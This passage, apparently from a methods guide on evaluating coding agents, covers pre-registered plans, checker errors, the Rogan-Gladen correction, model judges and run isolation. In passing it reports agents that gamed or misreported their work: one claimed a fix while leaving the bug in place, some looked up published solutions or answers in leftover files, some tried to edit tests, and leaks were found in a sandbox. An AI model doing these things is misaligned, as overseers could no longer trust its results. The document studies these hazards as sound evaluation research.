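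The same project shows why even clerical choices belong in the plan. Eleven runs were accidentally done twice when work moved between rented machines. For five of them, the two copies differed in score or in whether the agent had received a scheduled correction. Someone could have kept the better copy each time, but an assignment table drawn up before the runs determined which copy to use.

The plan should also state what the team will report if it finds no difference. *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (2026) compared ways of selecting code to show an agent on 71 multi-file tasks. The registration specified that a tie would be reported as the result, and the comparison ended in a tie.

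### Sealing the plan

A plan in a private file is weak evidence that the analysis was fixed in advance, because its owner can edit it after the runs. Pushing the plan to a public repository before the runs gives outsiders a copy to compare with the final report. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) lists its public commits in order and states which runs had not yet happened at each one. One early commit amends the plan because a model provider rejected the temperature setting. The amendment came before any of the runs it affected, so their results could not have prompted it.

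Another method uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if even one character does. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026), a study of models that complete computer-aided design programs, recorded the hash of an analysis script on 7 July 2026, the day before running the evaluations the script would analyse. Hashes are useful for hidden tests because a team can publish the hash without showing the agent the tests. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, froze the hidden tests this way and deposited the plan in Zenodo, a public research archive, the day before the runs. A hash doesn't show when it was made, so someone other than the team has to hold a dated copy.

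Software can also enforce the seal. Ding and colleagues' program won't start if the sealed files have changed. The team made five dated amendments before collecting the data they affected. Four later additions corrected the reporting and added a descriptive limit, without changing any run or rule.

A public plan makes mistakes visible. Dhuri meant to run two experimental conditions both with and without a filter that blocked forbidden requests, but because of a script error, they ran only with it. One agent also used its default model instead of the registered one. The report lists both departures from the plan. If the error is in the checker, the team can leave the sealed version unchanged and publish the correction beside it. The AGIBenchmark researchers did this when a second, separately written checker showed that the first had been too lenient about the evidence in three of 1,080 runs.

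### A registered test of an offline checker

Ding and colleagues registered two studies of checkers in 2026. The first was about whether to allow network access during grading. Checkers that download packages during grading depend on outside servers that can change, and an open network also lets an agent look up the published fix. Cutting the connection solves both problems, but a correct patch may then fail if it needs a package that the container lacks. Testing the reference solution won't reveal this problem if the packages it needs are already installed.

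The hypothesis was that the offline option of SWE-bench Pro v1, a benchmark of longer programming tasks, would reject at least 3% of the patches that the official checker had accepted. The researchers graded each patch three times in each of three settings:

- The baseline supplied the packages that a networked checker would have downloaded.
- The restricted setting was the offline option.
- The restored setting was also offline, but included the packages that the patch itself needed.

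A patch counted as lost only if it passed every baseline run, failed every restricted run with network errors in the logs, and passed every restored run. This definition separates the effect of the missing network from ordinary flakiness.

Their decision rule, which they called a gate, required at least 200 usable patches from at least two models. The hypothesis would pass if the weighted loss rate was at least 3%, its lower confidence bound was above 1%, and the losses came from at least five tasks. A complete and valid sample that fell short of these thresholds would count against the hypothesis, and a sample with failed controls would be inconclusive. The gate was not very sensitive. In simulations they ran before the data came in, the hypothesis passed only 40% to 48% of the time when the true loss rate was exactly 3%, and 88% to 95% of the time when it was 5%.

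The study covered 120 tasks and took 5,997 container runs. It drew 312 patches, of which 281 were usable and none was lost. The results did not support the hypothesis under the registered rule.

These results don't establish that the offline option is safe, because only the 59 Go patches, out of 281, had a changed configuration. For the other 222, written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, the three settings were identical, so none could be lost. If all 281 had been exposed to a change, zero losses would have put the 95% upper limit on the loss rate at about 1.1%. With 59, the limit is 4.95%, using a formula for zero failures that a later section derives. A loss rate of 3% therefore remained possible, and ruling it out would have required 99 exposed patches without a loss.

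Even the 4.95% upper limit is too low, because it treats the 59 patches as independent when they came from only 25 tasks. Counting tasks instead gives an upper limit of 11.29% on the share of tasks with a rejection. Of the 31 unusable patches, 11 failed to reproduce their official pass in the baseline, and counting those as losses would raise the weighted rate to 3.9%. The eligibility rule also removed a Go task whose reference solution failed offline because it could not download its packages. Excluding it was reasonable for a study of reversible losses, but anyone who adopts the offline option will encounter such tasks.

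The researchers then registered an extension to the 63 remaining Go tasks. This time, a single failed offline run would count as a rejection if the patch had passed the baseline. They found rejections on two of 59 eligible tasks (the match with the 59 patches is a coincidence). But on one of those two tasks, the reference solution had failed one of its three baseline runs, which the plan did not allow. They did not drop the task or repeat the run, and they reported the extension as inconclusive.

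All three failures came with the same crash in a program called Teleport. The crash also occurred in the baseline, which had all the packages, so the missing network can't be the whole explanation. A repeat of the control might well have passed and given a usable result, but only because the researchers had rerun the reference solution after seeing it fail. They suggest that future plans include running the reference solution repeatedly beforehand, excluding tasks that prove unstable, and reporting that this changes the set of tasks under study.

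The clearest evidence of a faulty checker came from preparatory work on 11 Go tasks, chosen because their reference solutions changed a dependency. The checker worked offline, using a store of packages built around the reference solution. That solution passed on all 11 tasks, so the usual control did not reveal a problem. But the checker rejected 6 of 15 other patches that had officially passed, and all six passed once their own packages were available. On one task, three models had each added a version of a small library that the reference solution did not use.

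The researchers picked these tasks because they were likely to have problems, so 6 in 15 is not an estimate of how common the problem is. It shows that checking that the reference solution passes is too weak a control on its own. For the import example, the team should also test the checker on at least one correct fix written differently, preferably with a different library.

### Re-running an archive of decisions

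In their second study, Ding and colleagues examined whether unstable verdicts could have changed decisions already made. They studied the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly modifies its own coding agent and scores the new versions on SWE-bench Verified. The best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87. The researchers reran 1,929 archived evaluations, each of one agent version on one task, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor, for a total of 11,574 runs.

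Reproducing the original checker required removing an agent's changes to test files before grading. The original system had done this, so its stored patches differed from the patches it graded. Comparing file sizes and checksums revealed the difference before the plan was sealed. Re-grading the old logs would not have revealed it, because that step applies no patch. A plan that names only the test files would omit the removal step.

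Two of the 1,929 evaluations gave unstable verdicts, both on one task. The version chosen as best and the ranking of three variants of the system did not change. Another 23 evaluations differed from the archive in all six reruns. Seven followed a revision of the list of required tests, and nine involved tests that fetch a web address, which the isolated containers could not reach. The last seven differences had no clear cause and disappeared when a co-author repeated everything on a second machine. Rebuilt container images later changed 16 majority verdicts (0.83%), which is a good reason to record the exact image in the plan.

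The unchanged decisions are weaker evidence than they may seem. The 13-task lead was known before the plan was sealed, and at least 13 verdicts would have had to flip in the right direction to overturn it. The study supports the decisions it examined, but it couldn't show how the same noise would affect a lead of one or two tasks. It also didn't test the many intermediate choices the system made.

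### What a sealed plan cannot repair

Pre-registration limits what people can change after seeing the results, but it doesn't affect whether the checker measures the right thing. Dhuri pre-registered automated checkers for certain kinds of bug, and they flagged 31 places in the agents' code. Dhuri then read each one without knowing which experimental condition it came from, and found that all 31 were false alarms.

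A registered prediction can appear to succeed because of a fault in the analysis. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) predicted how often two methods of analysing an agent's run would disagree on their top choice. The researchers expected 40% to 75% and would have abandoned the prediction below 20%. The methods disagreed in 68 of 70 cases, or 97.1%, and the researchers at first recorded the predicted direction as confirmed. They withdrew this after discovering that the method they were comparing against produced noise, which would by itself give about 97.1% disagreement. Running both methods on data with a known answer might have exposed the problem before they sealed the plan.

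Ding and colleagues' gate has a related weakness. Its minimum of 200 patches included patches that the offline option could not affect, so the study could meet every condition without answering the 3% question. A better plan would have counted only patches that the option could affect toward the minimum.

These cases support an argument against registering too early. Nobody can foresee every way a checker will go wrong, and many faults come to light only when someone reads failed runs. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide to writing tasks for agents that work at a command line, recommends reading failed runs and asking whether the agent failed because the task was hard or because it was unfair, for example because the instructions were incomplete or the tests too aggressive. Exploration can also produce the most useful number in a study, as it did with the 4.95%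 limit, which was not in Ding and colleagues' original plan.

Exploratory runs are useful, and a team can keep them out of its result. GameEngineBench revised its tests and instructions after preliminary failures, froze them, and then reran every agent on every task. In the import example, the team could make five trial runs, repair an ambiguous sentence in the bug report, discard the five results and seal the plan before starting the 20 runs that count. The team can still report analyses it thinks of later, labelled as exploratory.

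Nguyen's attempts to improve a small coding agent show why the fresh runs are needed. In three rounds of exploratory testing, the best new version beat the original by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 percentage points. Even if none of the five new versions were better than the original, the best of them would lead by 2.4 points on average by chance. Nguyen then tested each winner once on new tasks under a sealed rule. The first two scored 0.35 and 0.39 points below the original.

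The third gained 4.10 points, more than the 3.45 the rule required. But the rule also required at most a 2.5% probability that a gain this large would arise by chance if the change did nothing, and the probability was about 4%. Nguyen therefore recorded the improvement as "not confirmed". If the threshold had not already been set, it would have been tempting to choose 5%, which the result would have met.

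## When the checker is wrong

Even a sealed checker can pass a wrong result, usually because its tests don't cover the fault. It can also fail a correct result, usually because a test requires a detail that the task didn't specify. False passes raise the measured success rate and false failures lower it, so the rate can be too high, too low, or about right because the errors happen to cancel out.

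### Thin tests and unstated demands

SWE-bench and its successors take their tests from the change that originally fixed each bug. The developers wrote those tests to confirm their own fix. They had no reason to anticipate an agent's mistakes or a different solution that was equally good.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for false passes on SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write tests for untested code near each fix. The model then wrote plausible but incorrect fixes that still passed, and added tests to reject them. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

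In one task, Django had to give a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches passed although they would fail on a numeric one. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. Reviewers might therefore disagree about whether the new test, which uses a numeric password, is a fair check of robustness or an unstated requirement. If it is an unstated requirement, some of the 25 patches were acceptable.

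*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) studies tests that are too strict. In one example, a Django form crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The person who reported the bug asked only for the crash to stop, but the test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0". The test therefore fails a fix that returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates.

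False failures are hard to prove. A counterexample can show that a passing patch is wrong, but showing that a failing patch is right requires judging it against a loosely worded request. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read a task's description and tests and decide whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. On tasks with known answers, the pair flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. It also flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

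Aggarwal and Hu then checked the flags by running code. Claude loosened the unstated requirements in the flagged Verified tasks, and 61% of 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix now passed. But looser tests will pass more patches even if the original tests were fair. When they had Claude loosen tests on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. They therefore treat the gain from loosening the flagged tasks, 33 to 60 more solved tasks for each of the top 30 submissions, as an upper limit.

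That gain is 7 to 12 percentage points, while the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered the top 30 agents' scores by 14.6 points on average. A benchmark's overall score could be nearly right even if many of its individual verdicts are wrong, so it is of little help to a team that cares about one task.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks. An automatic filter examined each task's instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

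Investigator agents built on Codex explored each task's code, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts. They repeated this several times, and a researcher made the final judgment. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, forming a view from the task description, tests and reference solution before they looked at the filter's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

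| Fault | What is wrong | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Tests enforce implementation details that the prompt doesn't specify | Correct results fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits requirements that an agent could not reasonably infer | Correct results fail |
| Low-coverage tests | Tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete results pass |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Agents that follow the prompt fail |

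The engineers and the agents agreed less about what was wrong with a task, with their categories overlapping in 74% of cases. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which were the engineers' most frequent choice for 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither the engineers nor the agents examined the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so both totals leave out any faults the filter missed.

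OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro after finding similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, but has now withdrawn that recommendation. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks can account for at most about 70 points, so at least ten points of the 80.3% came from broken ones. Tests that check too little can explain some of those passes. Aggarwal and Hu point out that an agent can also meet an unstated requirement by guessing it, inferring it from the surrounding code or remembering the published fix.

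### Changes that pass but would not be merged

In March 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether project maintainers would merge (accept into their projects) changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four active maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes without being told who had written them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

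The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the reference solutions, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Some of the rejections probably reflect differences of taste between maintainers, and the setting was artificial, with old issues and none of the usual automatic checks. Maintainers who rejected about a third of these changes would presumably reject about a third of equally good changes by an agent, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its scaled score is 50%.

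After this scaling, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without the scaling. Even with the scaling, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the 68%. Because that figure is based on only 47 changes, the true rate could plausibly lie between 54% and 80%, which would scale the 34% in the example to anywhere from 43% to 63%.

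The gap is larger than the tests' own error, because maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour aren't meant to detect. But the maintainers also found changes that passed the tests without solving the problem or that broke other code, and those are test errors. A team that only wants to know whether a bug is gone can ignore the complaints about style, but they matter if the team wants to merge the agent's work unedited. In METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and much smaller study, reviewers estimated that test-passing changes needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, based on only four changes. Unlike human contributors, the agents in both studies had no chance to respond to a reviewer.

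METR's maintainers also reviewed some changes that had failed the tests. These changes covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid change on only one of them. Aggarwal and Hu's figure of 61% is much higher, but their patches came from tasks they had flagged for strict tests. METR's 27 tasks weren't a random sample either, and maintainers hold a change to a higher standard than a loosened test does.

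### Correcting the pass rate

If a team knows how often its checker errs, it can correct the pass rate. Until now, p has meant the probability that a run passes the checker. For the rest of this section, q is that probability, and p is the probability that a run's result is correct. The checker's sensitivity, s, is the share of correct results that it passes, and its false-pass rate, f, is the share of wrong results that it passes.

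A run can pass by being correct and accepted, or by being wrong and accepted, so:

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and its checker has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-pass rate of 0.10. Then q = 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74. In 1,000 runs, the expected counts are:

| | Correct result | Wrong result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker passes it | 720 | 20 | 740 |
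| Checker fails it | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Solving the equation for p recovers the true rate from the observed one:

p = (q − f) / (s − f) = (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers.

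The checker's errors also distort the count of false success claims. If this agent claimed success in every run, the team would record 260 claims as false, even though 80 of them would be true.

The false-pass rate, the share of wrong results that pass, is easy to confuse with the share of passes that are wrong. In the table, the false-pass rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%, while the share of passes that are wrong is 20 out of 740, or 2.7%. The 19.78% from *SWE-ABS* is a share of passes, so it can't be used as the false-pass rate in the formula. The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts, of which 3,959 failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong and the new tests are right, the original tests passed 2,184 of 6,143 wrong results, a false-pass rate of about 36%.

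An imperfect checker overstates the success rates of weak agents and understates those of strong ones. If it passes 10% of incorrect solutions and fails 10% of correct ones, the observed rate is too high for an agent that is right less than half the time and too low for one that is right more often. These errors also shrink the differences between agents, so true rates of 80% and 70% would appear as 74% and 66%.

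More runs don't help with any of this. They narrow the interval around the observed rate, which here is the wrong number. With an observed rate of 74%, the usual approximation gives these 95% intervals:

| Runs | Interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 65% to 83% |
| 1,000 | 71% to 77% |
| 10,000 | 73% to 75% |

Only the 100-run interval contains the true 80%. With more data, the team becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

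The correction moves the estimate to 80%, but the team has to learn s and f from somewhere, normally by labelling some results by hand. If it makes n runs and labels m₁ correct and m₀ wrong results, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[q(1 − q)/n + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

Extra runs shrink only the term that contains n. With 50 correct and 50 wrong results labelled, 1,000 runs give 80% plus or minus 9.2 points, and an unlimited number of runs would still give plus or minus 8.6. For an agent with a success rate this high, nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the estimate of the checker's sensitivity. Labelling 80 correct and 20 wrong results instead would reduce the 8.6 to 7.4. Lee and colleagues describe how to choose the split using a small pilot sample.

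### Where the correction breaks down

A few labels can greatly change the corrected rate. Edwards and colleagues discuss a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV and the corrected figure was 2.4%. The test's false-positive rate was estimated from a separate group of 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. Had that person tested negative, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%. The formula can also return impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one film catalogue were negative because one of the error rates was estimated from three labels.

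Checker errors are a worse problem on a single coding task, because a faulty test usually makes the same mistake in every run. A sensitivity of 0.90 across a benchmark can mean that one task in ten has a test that always rejects a certain kind of correct fix, not necessarily that each test rejects one correct result in ten at random.

Suppose an agent fixes the crash in the Django form in 80% of its runs, always by returning the submitted values. The test accepts only "0-0-0", so every run fails and the observed rate is 0%. Putting the benchmark's error rates into the formula gives (0 − 0.10) / 0.80, or −12.5%. If the test had been perfect, the observed rate would have been 80%, and the formula would have raised it to 87.5%. The formula is wrong in both cases because it uses the benchmark's average error rates, which don't match those of either test. Flaky tests are an exception because their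 errors vary between runs. Running the reference solution repeatedly can show how often a flaky test wrongly fails it.

Over many tasks, these mistakes may average out, but only if faulty tests are no more common on tasks that are hard for the agent. Aggarwal and Hu found that harder tasks were flagged more often. A checker's error rates can also depend on which model's work it is grading. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested reusing a judge's error rates from one model to evaluate another. On biology exam questions, the difference s − f for one judge was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In one comparison, reusing the rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

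A team with one task can't assume that a published error rate applies to its own tests. It has to find out what those tests would accept and reject.

### What a passing check covers

Even a test that developers wrote for a specific bug can miss that bug. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, traced how particular patches passed their tests. In one Django task, a command called flush was supposed to send waiting output immediately but did nothing. The official test writes some text, calls flush, writes again and then checks whether the underlying output was flushed at any point.

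An agent running Qwen3-Coder-30B made every write flush automatically, left the flush command broken, and claimed to have fixed the bug. The test passed because the writes had produced the flushes it checked for. When Gao then cleared the record after a write and called flush on its own, nothing happened. The patch had also introduced a crash on outputs that support writing but not flushing.

An agent running Devstral Small 2 repaired the command properly, and its patch got the same result as the other patch on the official test, which failed before the change and passed after it. Analyzing those results alone could not distinguish the two patches, however many times the team repeated the test. The test had another weakness. With the correct repair in place, it still passed when Gao removed the call to flush, apparently because Python flushes an output when it disposes of it.

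A pass is therefore evidence about the tested operation under the conditions of the test. In the import example, a checker that only counted records would pass an agent that imported the second-to-last record twice. The team's checker would catch this error because it compares the records themselves, but a pass is still not evidence about file formats or sizes that the team didn't test.

Running more of the project's existing tests is an easy way to widen the coverage. In two of Gao's other cases, patches passed the selected checks but failed tests the project already had. Gao's 118 repair attempts used two fairly small models on 31 tasks picked because they suited the question, so they show how such passes arise but not how common they are.

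### Model judges and human reviewers

A team that doubts its tests can get a second opinion. A language model can read every patch at the cost of one call each, but its errors may be larger than those of the tests. Advani's judges put too much trust in confident closing messages, and judges that read code have their own problems. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had three models judge patches by 35 agents for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the patches that had failed the tests and rejected 22% of those that had passed. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66% of the failed patches. (Some of those may have been correct patches that strict tests had rejected.)

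For GPT-6 Sol, s − f is only about 0.38, so correcting the pass rate it reports would make the uncertainty about 2.6 times as wide. The share of failed patches it accepted ranged from 2% to 69% depending on the agent and was generally higher for more capable agents, so a team that measured the judge's errors on last year's agent would probably underestimate them on this year's.

Other judges reject too much correct work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which 12 models judged hardware designs. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models judging code without running it rejected more correct programs when the prompt was more elaborate.

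Models are more useful for finding a checker's mistakes when they produce something the team can run. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used two families of models to look for wrong patches that had passed, and required a counterexample to confirm each one. The researchers turned those counterexamples into 493 new tests. Two researchers then reviewed 15 of the supposed false passes without seeing the models' verdicts. One judged the patch wrong in 10 cases and the other in 12. A person still needs to check each counterexample, because its input may be one that the task never required the program to handle.

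People can apply standards that nobody has written down, but they are slow and often disagree. OpenAI needed five engineers per task, and METR's maintainers turned down a third of the changes their own projects had merged. Comparing a patch with the reference solution doesn't settle whether the patch is correct either. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed from the developers' code. They recommend recording uncertain cases as uncertain instead of labelling them correct or incorrect.

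A review also has to cover results that nobody suspects. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) manually checked 150 errors that a model judge had reported in customer-service runs, and confirmed 89% of them. This check measures the judge's false alarms, but not how many errors it missed.

In the import example, a reviewer could read all 20 results without knowing which the checker had passed. Suppose the reviewer finds that one of the 3 failures is a correct fix and one of the 17 passes is wrong. The count of correct results is still 17, because the checker's two mistakes cancel out in the total. The team should repair the checker before running the agent again.

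## Repeating runs in isolation

Once the checker is sound, the team can start the runs whose results it will report. Twenty runs give 20 separate pieces of evidence only if no run can affect another and no agent can access the answer. If the first run in the import example succeeds and leaves its corrected code in a folder that later runs share, the other 19 could pass by reusing that code. The team would then have 20 passes but evidence of only one success.

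### One isolated run, step by step

*Zero2Repo* splits each run into two phases. The agent first works in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files and programs. The checker then evaluates a copy of the result in a separate container. The same design works for bug fixes.

Each run starts in a new container made from a stored image, so no files, installed packages or background programs carry over from earlier runs. The image holds the starting code and the tools, but not the hidden tests or the reference solution. It can still leak an answer. CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards agency NIST, found that some agents in its own evaluations had discovered an answer in a leftover configuration file, and that others had looked at later changes in a project's history. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 change requests written by engineers,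 hides each project's later history and keeps the tests in a folder that the agent's account can't open.

Every run has to use the same versions and budget. An update halfway through 20 runs would leave ten runs each of two different agents. The team therefore records the harness version, the model name, the settings and the limits on time, memory and processors. Small differences can be hard to notice. Nguyen built a local copy of a competition's test system in which the name given to the model made the software label tool output differently, so the model received different text. Runs still finished and got ordinary scores, solving 3 and 5 of 24 tasks, compared with 4 and 4 on the competition's type of machine. Only a comparison of the prompts revealed the fault. Nguyen's later system does not start unless the hashes of eight components match the recorded values.

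The agent needs a connection to its model, but it may not need the rest of the internet. CAISI gave its agents internet access so they could install packages, but they sometimes used it to look up published solutions or read newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. *Zero2Repo* instead installs the packages in advance, blocks code-hosting sites, and prevents installation of the project that the agent is meant to rebuild. Successful lookups were fairly rare in CAISI's logs, but a copied fix is no evidence that the agent can repair a bug nobody has fixed yet. Blocking the internet also makes the test less realistic, since a developer's agent will usually have access and may do better with it. A team testing a private, unsolved bug has less reason to block access.

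Each run also needs a new session with no memory of earlier ones. Some harnesses save notes or conversation logs, so a later run could start from an earlier run's diagnosis, right or wrong. The agent must not see the checker's verdict either, so *Zero2Repo* stores it only for analysis. A team that plans to use the agent with saved notes can load the same notes at the start of every run.

In *Zero2Repo*, the agent submits by writing a marker file, and ending the session without one counts as no submission. A program then copies the project folder into a new container, including the agent's own tests and anything it built or installed in the folder, but not changes made elsewhere, such as system-wide packages. A fix that depends on changes outside the folder will therefore fail, as it would on a colleague's machine. The instructions have to explain this, or agents will fail for breaking a rule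 they weren't told about.

The checker adds the hidden tests only now, with the network switched off, so the agent could not read or edit them. CAISI saw agents try to change the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the changes didn't help them because the scoring system restores the original tests first. Keeping the copy also lets the team rerun the checker on the same result if it crashes, without repeating the agent's work.

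Containers do not guarantee isolation. Early versions of Nguyen's system passed all their own scripted escape tests, but independent AI agents reviewing the system kept finding serious leaks. All nine came through things the host machine shared with the container, such as the model server and the steps that handled the agent's files outside the container, and none broke the container itself. The final version withstood 200 scripted attacks, and the reviewers found no serious leaks in it. One run can still slow another down through the shared model server, which matters when runs have a time limit.

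### Counting timeouts and breakdowns

In *Zero2Repo*, 172 of the 306 runs failed, and 51 of those failed runs have no complete result from the checker. The agent ran out of time in 28 of the 51, stopped without submitting in 19, and used up its tokens in three. In the remaining run, the tests stopped partway.

The plan for the import example already counts timeouts as failures and allows one repeat after a machine fault, but it has to cover the other cases too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, asked agents to speed up scientific programs. They counted a run as a failure if the agent caused it to end, for example by running out of time or memory. If the machines or the model service broke down, they replaced the run with a new one fixed in advance. *SpecPath* (2026), which tests agents on different histories of the same requirements, draws the line in much the same place,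 but it excludes the broken runs and reports how many it lost. The team's full rule could look like this:

| How the run ended | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The checker failed the submitted result | Failure |
| The agent reached its time, step or token limit | Failure |
| The agent stopped without submitting | Failure |
| The agent's programs ran out of memory | Failure, if the limit allows for brief peaks |
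| The machine or the model service broke down | One replacement run, keeping both records |
| The checker broke down | Run the checker again on the saved result |

A run that times out counts as a failure because the time budget is part of the test, and a developer who waits two hours and gets nothing has no fix.

Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated runs that reached the step or token limit, which may have affected their ranking. They did this for 27 runs by Claude Opus 5.5, 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash and two by Grok 4.6. Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3%, while GPT-6 Astra, which had no such runs, scored 63.7%. If the 27 runs had scored zero and been spread evenly over the tasks, Opus 5.5 would have scored about 64%, almost the same as Astra. The runs were probably concentrated on tasks where Opus 5.5 did badly anyway, so the real effect would be smaller. Gemini had no valid run on one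 task, and its score leaves that task out.

Runs stopped by a provider's safety system are harder to classify. In *Accelerate Bench*, this happened to three of Claude Opus 5.5's runs, which were flagged for cybersecurity or biology content. Liu and colleagues counted them as failures, which gave a score of 59.4%. On the other 29 tasks, the score was 65.6%. The lower score is more relevant to someone who needs cybersecurity or biology work done, but someone whose tasks would never trigger the safety system can use the higher one.

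How a team treats timeouts also affects the share of failures that the agent claims as successes. A run that times out has no final message, so the agent has claimed nothing. Suppose the third failure in the import example had been a timeout. If the team counts it, the agent passed 17 of 20 runs and claimed success in 2 of its 3 failures. If the team drops it, the success rate rises from 85% to 89%, and the share of failures claimed as successes rises from 67% to 100%. The share of success claims that are false stays at 2 out of 19.

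Even excluding genuine breakdowns can bias a result. Longer runs have more time to hit a service error, and they may be long because the agent is struggling. A team that can't replace its lost runs can at least report what the pass rate would be if they had all failed and if they had all passed. If it loses 2 of 20 runs and 16 of the other 18 pass, the observed rate is 89%, but the rate for all 20 could have been anywhere from 80% to 90%.

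### What machine limits do to results

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how memory and processor limits changed scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Container software has one setting for the resources it reserves for a container and another for the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the same value, so a brief peak in memory use could end a run. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

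Anthropic then tried six resource settings with the same model and harness. Raising the limit to three times the benchmark's specification cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate hardly changed because most of the killed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points. The extra resources made new methods possible, such as installing large libraries or running memory-intensive tests. The success rate was 6 points higher without limits than with the strictest ones.

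One task asks the agent to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing the usual Python data libraries and run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and stay well below the memory limit. Which approach works depends on the machine's memory. Memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times as much added 1.54 points.

Time limits can matter even more. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou et al., 2026) reports that more than half of the failed runs on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench had timed out. With GPT-5.4, the Codex harness scored about 20 points higher than a simpler one called Terminus-2, but allowing up to 32 times as long closed most of the gap. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 was mainly slower, which matters much less for an overnight job than for a developer waiting on the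 result.

The team should therefore choose limits that match how it will use the agent, and report them with the result. If it has no particular machine in mind, it can follow the maintainers of Terminal-Bench. For version 4.0, they ran tasks with plenty of spare resources, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. That version has fewer timeouts and errors than the previous one. For a single task, a few trial runs with generous limits would serve the same purpose. Limits seem to matter less while the checker runs. Ding and colleagues saw few verdicts change when they cut processor power or rebuilt the container images.

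### What repetition samples

Even with all of this fixed, repeated runs still vary because the model chooses tokens randomly and because the hosted service and the environment vary. For example, a command may take slightly longer than usual and hit a time limit.

Repeated runs capture only the variation that occurs while they take place, so twenty runs on one afternoon show how the agent performs with the service as it was that afternoon. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly when it is busy, though it did not measure this formally. It suggests spreading runs over several times of day and several days. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka looked for drift in one set of 156 runs and found none, as the first and second halves had the same average to four decimal places.

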